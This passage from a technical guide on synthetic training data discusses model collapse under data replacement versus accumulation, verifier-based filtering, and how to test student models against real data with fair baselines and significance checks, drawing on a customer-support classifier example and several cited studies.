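accumulating: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/2² + … + 1/T²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round t, the newest dataset is 1/t of the total, so its noise moves the estimate 1/t as far as it would alone and adds 1/t² as much squared error. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column shows the error when each round replaces all the data with a new set as large as the accumulated one.

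| Rounds | Replaced | Replaced by a growing dataset | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the synthetic data never helps in this setting. If a developer ignored the synthetic data and kept the first model, the error would stay at 1.

The language-model experiments used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In each round, the researchers trained a new model from scratch. The table gives the loss on held-out stories.

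| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulated | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

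Replacing the data made every model worse, and the decline was much larger with low-temperature sampling. For the first GPT-2 model, replacing the data with a growing synthetic dataset still gave a loss of 2.18 in round 4, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the advantage of accumulation.

Accumulation lowered the loss slightly, but the models also trained for longer as the dataset grew. In the experiments with a fifth of the stories, adding three rounds of generated stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, whereas training three times on the original stories lowered it to 1.99. This suggests that repeating the original data is a more efficient way to get the same benefit.

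Accumulation also doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### Conflicting definitions

Whether these results count as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the accumulation study, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define collapse by the error on real data, as any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Four define it by changes in the generated data, as the loss of variance, of rare content or of whole categories, or the appearance of invented content. Under the last, collapse means that performance no longer improves at the usual rate as data is added.

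In the normal distribution example above, the variance shrinks to zero whether the variance formula divides by n or n − 1. The error grows without limit only with n − 1, because the mean then keeps taking steps of the same average size. With n, the steps shrink along with the variance. In another case, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

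A similar difference explains much of the apparent conflict with Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study one round of regression on mixed data and ask whether a larger dataset still improves the model. If a fixed share p of the data is synthetic and differs systematically from the real data, the extra error approaches

p² × (mismatch between synthetic and real data)

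as the dataset grows. It never reaches zero, so even 1% of synthetic data eventually stops further data from helping.

This limit can be very low. In the earlier example of average complaint length, the generator's bias gave a squared error of 0.04. With 1% synthetic data, the limit is 0.01² × 0.04 = 0.000004, which equals the chance error from 250,000 real complaints. The limit rises to 0.01 with 50% synthetic data, which equals the chance error from 100 real complaints. A small synthetic share therefore matters mainly when there is a lot of real data.

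Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally degrade more when the mismatch is large. This trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, but size alone doesn't remove the problem.

### Checking the data in every round

A verifier can add outside information in each round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a verifier that may be wrong and answers only "yes" or "no", accepting examples close to what it would predict. At first, filtering can improve the student model by reducing random error, but over many rounds the student converges to the verifier's estimate, including its mistakes. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate.

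Suppose the verifier's estimate of the average complaint length is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Using this verifier would eventually help a team with 25 real complaints, whose squared error starts at 0.04, but hurt a team with 1,000, whose squared error starts at 0.001.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. Its digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they ended up looking similar to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

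Stricter checking doesn't always help, even if the verifier is perfect. Sheen and Zhou (2026) explain in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that a strict verifier leaves fewer examples and may select the cases that the model already handles well. Some extra randomness in generation can help, because the accepted examples then include answers that correct the model's errors. When training updates all the parameters, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round if the verifier is strict enough relative to this randomness and enough examples remain. When training updates only some of the parameters, making the verifier stricter can first lower the error and then raise it.

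A verifier that relies on a narrow sample of the data can itself cause collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that can't share patient data. Each keeps the generated examples that most resemble its own records. In their model, this drives the variance to zero even when the data accumulates, because every round adds another batch from the same narrow region. The support team would have this problem if it repeatedly selected complaints similar to its two known battery incidents.

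The experiments testing this idea used image generators. Ten parties held uneven collections of real images, and a quarter of the generated images were kept in each round. The table shows results after ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. FID measures the distance from real images, so lower is better. Recall measures how much of the variety in the real images the generated images cover.

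| Selection method | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Images near the centres of clusters in the generated set | 102 | 0.40 |
| Images near the average of the local real images | 116 | 0.35 |
| Images matching the variation in the local real images | 115 | 0.47 |
| Combined reference from all parties | 85 | 0.57 |
| Separate scores from all parties, combined | 71 | 0.58 |

Both methods that relied on one party's real images did worse than random selection, but they did better on a dataset of faces, so a narrow reference isn't always harmful. The combined methods, which don't require the parties to exchange their raw images, had the lowest FID on all three datasets. The experimental conditions were also harsher than in ordinary accumulation, because the accumulated pool excluded the original training images.

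### When nobody knows which data is real

Web text seldom comes with a reliable label saying whether a person wrote it. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study learners that receive new data every round but can't tell which examples are real. A share α comes from the previous model. When the task is to estimate an average from all the data so far, the squared error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

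1/t if α ≤ 1/2, and 1/t^(2(1 − α)) if α > 1/2

Reducing the error about tenfold takes ten times as many rounds if at most half of the new data is synthetic, 100 times as many if 75% is, and 100,000 times as many if 90% is. If all the data added after the first round is synthetic, the error stays near the π²/6 limit found for accumulation.

Classification can be worse. Suppose the first dataset contains no complaints about child locks, and the first classifier labels such complaints "billing". It then labels some of the new training data, and staff label the rest correctly. If more than half of the labels in each generation come from the previous classifier, the wrong labels for these complaints may always outnumber the correct ones. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors would then never learn the correct label.

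Other methods can recover as long as some new labels are real. The learner has access to the previous classifier, so any label that disagrees with its prediction must come from a person. Amin and colleagues use these disagreements to build a method whose error goes to zero for any synthetic share α below 1. The method assumes that human labels are always correct and ignores how much computation it needs, so it isn't practical for language models, but it shows that learning is still possible with a high share of synthetic labels.

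Real systems also learn from several other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such systems as a network, with an arrow from each generator to every model that learns from it. Real datasets and models that no longer change count as stable sources. Under the paper's assumptions, a model avoids collapse if every model that feeds into it, directly or indirectly, can be traced back to a stable source. In one example, a model that learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output still collapses.

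### Which conditions match practice

Completely replacing real data with synthetic data is unrealistic for web pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that leading developers already hold large collections of older human text. They expect datasets and computing power to keep growing, data quality to improve, and synthetic text to accumulate alongside real text while the real share falls. In that case, they think error is unlikely to rise without limit, but they expect some rare content to disappear.

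Developers filter the available text and train on a selection, so accumulation isn't an exact description either. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilise when models train on random subsets of accumulated data, though they knew of no proof. They also argue that with datasets as large as the web, total collapse to a single output would take trillions of generations. But a fact that appears only once or twice in the training data can disappear in the next generation, however large the dataset is.

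The rephrasing methods in the previous section are safer than the loop in the OPT experiment, because each new text starts from a real document and developers usually mix the results with real text. Repeated self-training on mathematics or code is closer to the replacement setting, but running the code or comparing answers provides a largely independent check. The riskiest case is a model that trains mainly on its own output, with only another model's judgment or a few local examples as a check.

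When the support team updates its classifier each year, it should keep every staff-labelled message, add newly labelled ones, and record whether each label came from a person or a model. If it generates more complaints, it should use the original generator with real seeds instead of last year's synthetic complaints as examples. The generator's own biases will remain, but another round of copying won't compound them.

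## Testing whether the trained model does better on real data

A dataset can pass every check in the earlier sections and still produce a student that does no better on real inputs, so a developer has to test the student on real data. The developer also has to compare it with alternatives that might have done as well with less effort.

### Two sets of real test data

The main test set should come from the same source as the inputs the student will handle, and nobody should use it for seeds, filters or choosing between prompts. The support team has 200 such messages. The team also needs a second real test set from another time or place, such as next year's complaints or those from the new country. Ashok and May would have missed most of the harm from replacing human examples if they had used only a single test set from the original source.

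A score on generated test data can't replace a score on either set. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives an extreme example from image recognition, using classifiers trained on the output of 13 image generators. The table shows three of the generators.

| Training images | Accuracy on new images from the same generator | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
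| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A developer who relied only on the generated test images would have chosen SDXL Turbo, although it was nearly the worst source of training data. The classes in its images were probably very easy to tell apart.

### What to compare the student with

The support team should test its student against at least four alternatives:

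| Alternative | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| A student trained on the real messages alone | Whether the generated messages help at all |
| The same, with the real messages repeated until training takes as many steps | Whether longer training explains the gain |
| The generator, prompted to classify each message directly | Whether the team needs a student |
| A student trained on the real messages plus as many new human labels as the same money would buy | Whether generating was the best use of the budget |

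The last comparison depends on which costs one includes. At the prices quoted earlier for film-review sentences, $14.37 buys either 3,000 generated examples or about 144 to 195 human labels. Staff time spent writing prompts and reading output also costs money, and staff could have used that time for labelling.

The team should train each student several times with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can give quite different results. If it has the resources, it should also generate the dataset more than once. More runs don't make up for a small test set, since every run is scored on the same test messages.

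### How large a gain has to be

Suppose a student gets 80% of 1,000 test items right. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of this score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. Another student scores 81.5% on a different sample of 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference combines both errors and comes to about 1.8 points. The gain of 1.5 points is smaller than that, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2.0 to +5.0 points. With separate test sets, each student would need nearly 6,000 items before a gain of this size was twice its standard error.

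Testing both students on the same items usually helps a lot. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the number that only the new student gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right. With n items, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table shows three ways to get the same gain on the same 1,000 items.

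| Only new student right | Only old student right | Gain | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 148 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.9 |
| 60 | 45 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 3.0 |

In the top row, the students' mistakes are unrelated, and pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the students agree on nearly everything, and a gain of 1.5 points is unlikely to be chance. A common rule of thumb is that the gain should be at least twice its standard error. Researchers therefore need to report how often the students disagreed, or at least publish their individual answers.

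Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, but a paired bootstrap works. A program draws 1,000 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in macro-F1 between the students on that sample. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the true difference.

No method can estimate recall precisely for a class with very few test items. The support team's test set has only eight safety complaints, so if the student finds six of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. If safety complaints are as common in other messages as in the test set, the team would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen messages to get 100 of them.

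### Replacing human examples with generated ones

*Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (Lee, Pujara and colleagues, 2023) compares RoBERTa-large trained on human datasets with the same model trained on an equal number of generated examples. It reports gains of up to 17.5% on out-of-distribution data from training on the generated examples. GPT-3.5 produced as many examples as each human dataset contained for about $5 or less, starting from a prompt with one real example that showed the required format. Each call produced five new examples, which served as format examples for later calls. The best of four ways of choosing among them was tree selection, which used all of them in turn and kept later examples closer to the original one.

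The generated data did much worse on the larger datasets, although the abstract calls the in-distribution results comparable. With tree selection, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 48.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 85.6% to 69.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Accuracy rose on three of the ten tasks.

In the out-of-distribution tests, the students trained for one dataset answered real questions from a similar one. The table shows six of the ten pairs.

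| Trained for | Tested on | Human data | Best of four generated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | WinoGrande | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| WinoGrande | PIQA | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | RiddleSense | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| RiddleSense | CommonsenseQA | 40.9% | 43.4% |
| PubMedQA | BioASQ | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| StrategyQA | CREAK | 49.3% | 57.7% |

The 17.5% gain is the rise from 67.1% to 81.4% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The paper divides the 14.3-point difference by the higher score. It lists this as a test on PubMedQA, but the scores fit BioASQ's 140 test questions and not PubMedQA's 500. The gain is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the baseline is suspicious. A student trained on one of the generated datasets also scored exactly 67.14% on BioASQ in the in-distribution test, so each of the two models may have repeated one answer for every question. The human version of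 PubMedQA has only 450 training examples, which may have been too few for the baseline student to learn from.

The same problem affects other pairs. On CREAK, students trained on the human data and on three of the four generated datasets all scored exactly 49.27%, about what guessing would give on questions with two answers. The comparisons between CommonsenseQA and RiddleSense are more convincing, because the students trained on human data did far better than the 20% expected from guessing. The gains there were only about two points, for the best of four attempts on roughly 1,200 questions.

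Generated data did better in a later comparison on reasoning tasks. Kessler and colleagues trained small models on equal numbers of original and synthetic examples, and the synthetic examples produced large gains on all four datasets over three runs. Much of the gain remained when they kept the original questions and replaced only the answers. The generated answers had better formatting and showed the reasoning. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, replacing the questions too made the result slightly worse. A developer with plenty of real questions might therefore get most of the benefit by generating worked answers to them.

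### Adding generated examples to real ones

Most developers keep their real data, so the more practical test is whether generated examples improve a student that also trains on real data. Chitale, Santra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Scalability of LLM-Based Data Augmentation for Retrieval*, using retrieval models, which find the documents that best match a search query. They started with 532,000 real query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a web search dataset, and had Llama 3.1 write more queries for the dataset's 8.8 million passages. They then tested the students on MS MARCO and 12 out-of-distribution datasets.

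Recall@100 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results. NDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, before and after adding five queries per passage from the 70-billion-parameter generator.

| Student | Recall@100, real data | Recall@100, with generated | NDCG@10, real data | NDCG@10, with generated |
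|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.9 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Contriever | 68.5 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| E5 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 49.0 | 43.4 |

BERT found more of the relevant documents but ranked them slightly worse. Contriever and E5, which were already pretrained for retrieval, found no more of them on average and ranked documents clearly worse. Chitale and colleagues emphasise recall because a second model can reorder the results. That is reasonable for a system with such a model, but a system that shows users the first ten results would have got worse.

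The averages also combine very different results. With the generated queries, BERT's recall rose from 85.6 to 92.2 on scientific claims but fell from 90.4 to 69.5 on FEVER's claims about Wikipedia topics. This drop disappeared when Mistral 7B wrote the queries instead of Llama. The researchers think Mistral's queries kept the specific facts in each passage, whereas Llama's drifted towards the general subject. Asking Llama for several types of query, including claims to check, also reduced the drop.

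More data and a larger generator made little difference. Generating queries for a quarter of the passages raised BERT's recall to 66.0, and covering the rest added 0.4. The 8-billion-parameter generator gave 65.1, about a point less than the 70-billion one. With the smaller generator, one query for every passage worked better than five queries for a quarter of them, despite producing fewer queries in total. The gains levelled off even with varied query types.

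Even BERT's gain in recall may be partly due to extra training. Every student went through its training set 15 times, so the one with the full generated set trained on more than 80 times as many pairs as the one with the real pairs. The study did not repeat the real pairs to make the amount of training equal.

A smaller study from 2026 found no benefit on real data. Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, trained a retrieval model to find "skills", written procedures that an AI agent can load for a task, in a collection of 34,396. They had 75 real tasks with known useful skills, and GPT-5 wrote another 1,669. Recall@10 on the real tasks was as follows:

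| Training data | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.4% |
| Generated tasks | 57.8% |
| Real tasks | 60.7% |
| Real and generated tasks | 58.6% |

The student models trained on real data never saw the test tasks. Differences of two or three points on 75 tasks may be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the generated tasks helped. The generated tasks were also poorly labelled. A random draw partly determined which skills counted as correct, and the skill that GPT-5 had written the task for counted only 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against generated data in general.

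In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 generated most of a larger training set with better checks. This time there were three test sets:

| Student | 21 real tasks | 2,414 generated tasks | 10 real tasks from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9% | 53.4% | 85.0% |
| Strong fine-tuning | 50.7% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 54.0% | 60.8% | 85.0% |

Strong fine-tuning raised scores on generated tasks but lowered them on real ones. In the last column, six tasks got worse and none got better. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The paper gives the average drop as 20 points in one place and 40 in another. Gentle fine-tuning changed less of the model, used a lower learning rate and penalised departures from the model's original behaviour. This prevented most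 of the drop on real tasks, but scores still improved only on generated ones. Murtaza and colleagues describe this gain as a 14% improvement on in-distribution data, which here means data from the generator.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) added rephrased notes to the training data for a model that assigns diagnosis codes, then tested it on notes written by people. All the F1 scores rose, with micro-F1 on rare codes rising from 0.03 to 0.10. The improvement was statistically significant, though 0.10 is still too low for coding without human checks. The rephrasing prompts mentioned neither the task nor the codes, so the same notes could help with other tasks. The reported baseline was trained on the original notes alone. Training another model on repeated copies of those notes would show how much the new wording contributed.

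Generated data helps least when real data already works well. In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), classifiers trained on real samples from three families of malicious apps were nearly perfect. Adding generated samples made them slightly worse, and classifiers trained on generated samples alone did much worse on real ones.

### Epiplexity and the effect of extra training

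In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) instead try to generate text that will help a student model with tasks nobody has chosen yet. They guide generation with epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed. Epiplexity is the size of the program that, within a fixed computing budget, gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it can't predict.

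Nobody can find that program directly, so they estimate epiplexity from training:

S ≈ Σᵢ [log 1/Pᵢ(xᵢ) − log 1/P_M(xᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on token xᵢ, and P_M is the finished model. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The table gives a simplified example that uses the average loss in each quarter of training and treats the last quarter's average as the final loss.

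| Text | Loss in each quarter | Sum above the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary articles | 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.2 | 2.9 |

The model learns the repeated phrase almost at once and never learns the random characters. Only the articles keep teaching it something.

The researchers started with two copies of GPT-2, a generator and a student. In each round, the generator wrote a batch of text without a prompt, the student trained on it, and reinforcement learning rewarded the generator according to how much the batch lowered the student's loss on a mixture of earlier and current generated text. After 6,000 rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the student on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and compared it with students trained on other generated text. The table gives averages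 and standard deviations over three runs. CoLA is the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Generated text used for extra training | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 ± 1.6 | 26.1 ± 9.5 |
| From unchanged GPT-2 | 76.0 ± 0.2 | 38.6 ± 2.2 |
| From a generator rewarded for epiplexity | 76.7 ± 0.3 | 41.5 ± 3.2 |
| From a generator rewarded for predictable text | 75.9 ± 0.3 | 37.5 ± 2.6 |

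The full gain is 2.8 points, but text from unchanged GPT-2 accounts for 2.1 of them. Most of the gain comes from CoLA, on which the original model's results varied widely between runs. Text from the generator rewarded for predictability produced a similar gain, even though nearly half of the four-token sequences in its samples repeated an earlier one. The content of the text may therefore matter less than the extra training, which could make later fine-tuning more reliable.

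Su and colleagues call the GLUE results preliminary, and two of their comparisons limit the claim. Extra training made the student worse at predicting real web text, raising its perplexity from 24.7 to 27.4. Students trained on the same number of real tokens also did about as well as those trained on generated tokens. Generated text therefore offers no clear advantage to a developer who has more real text, though a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

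### Which gains survive a fairer comparison

Few studies include a baseline trained on repeated real data, and the results of those described earlier differ. Generated data did no better than repetition for El Emam's patient records or for the children's stories used by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In the pretraining runs by Roberts and colleagues, however, rewritten text did better than repetition once real text was scarce enough.

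For languages such as Welsh and Telugu, Pecher and colleagues' results support using a student model instead of the generator, but they don't support replacing human labels with generated data. The hardest test for generated data is whether it beats human labelling on the same budget, and Ashok and May's estimates suggest that this depends on the task.

### When generated inputs are too clean

Generated inputs are usually tidier than real ones, a common failure that is easy to miss because every score looks good until people use the system. Customers misspell words, paste order numbers, describe two problems at once and send fragments like "charger melted?? burnt smell", while a generator asked for complaints tends to write complete sentences about one clear problem. The same gap exists in medicine, where *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation*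 (2025) points out that earlier generated notes did not fully capture the abbreviations, negations and idioms of real ones.

Filters can widen the gap between generated and real messages, because a garbled complaint looks like an error and a confident classifier may reject it. The team won't see the problem if it tests on held-out generated messages or corrects the spelling in its real test set.

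The team can find it by leaving the real test messages exactly as customers typed them and scoring the untidy ones separately. Suppose 50 of the 200 messages contain fragments, abbreviations or several misspellings:

| Test messages | Student trained on real messages | Student trained on real and generated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 81% | 97% |
| Real, tidy (150) | 80% | 94% |
| Real, untidy (50) | 76% | 62% |
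| All real (200) | 79% | 86% |

The generated messages raise overall accuracy by 7 points but lower it by 14 on untidy messages. This matters if people write untidily when they are frightened or in a hurry, as they might be after a product has caught fire. The drop amounts to only seven of the 50 untidy messages, so the team should label more untidy messages before deciding how serious it is.

The team can then put other real untidy messages into the prompt as seeds, and check that the filter doesn't remove complaints written in the same way. Adding random typing errors helps less, because it doesn't reproduce the missing context or the mixture of problems in real complaints. After each change, the team should test on fresh real messages, not the same 50.
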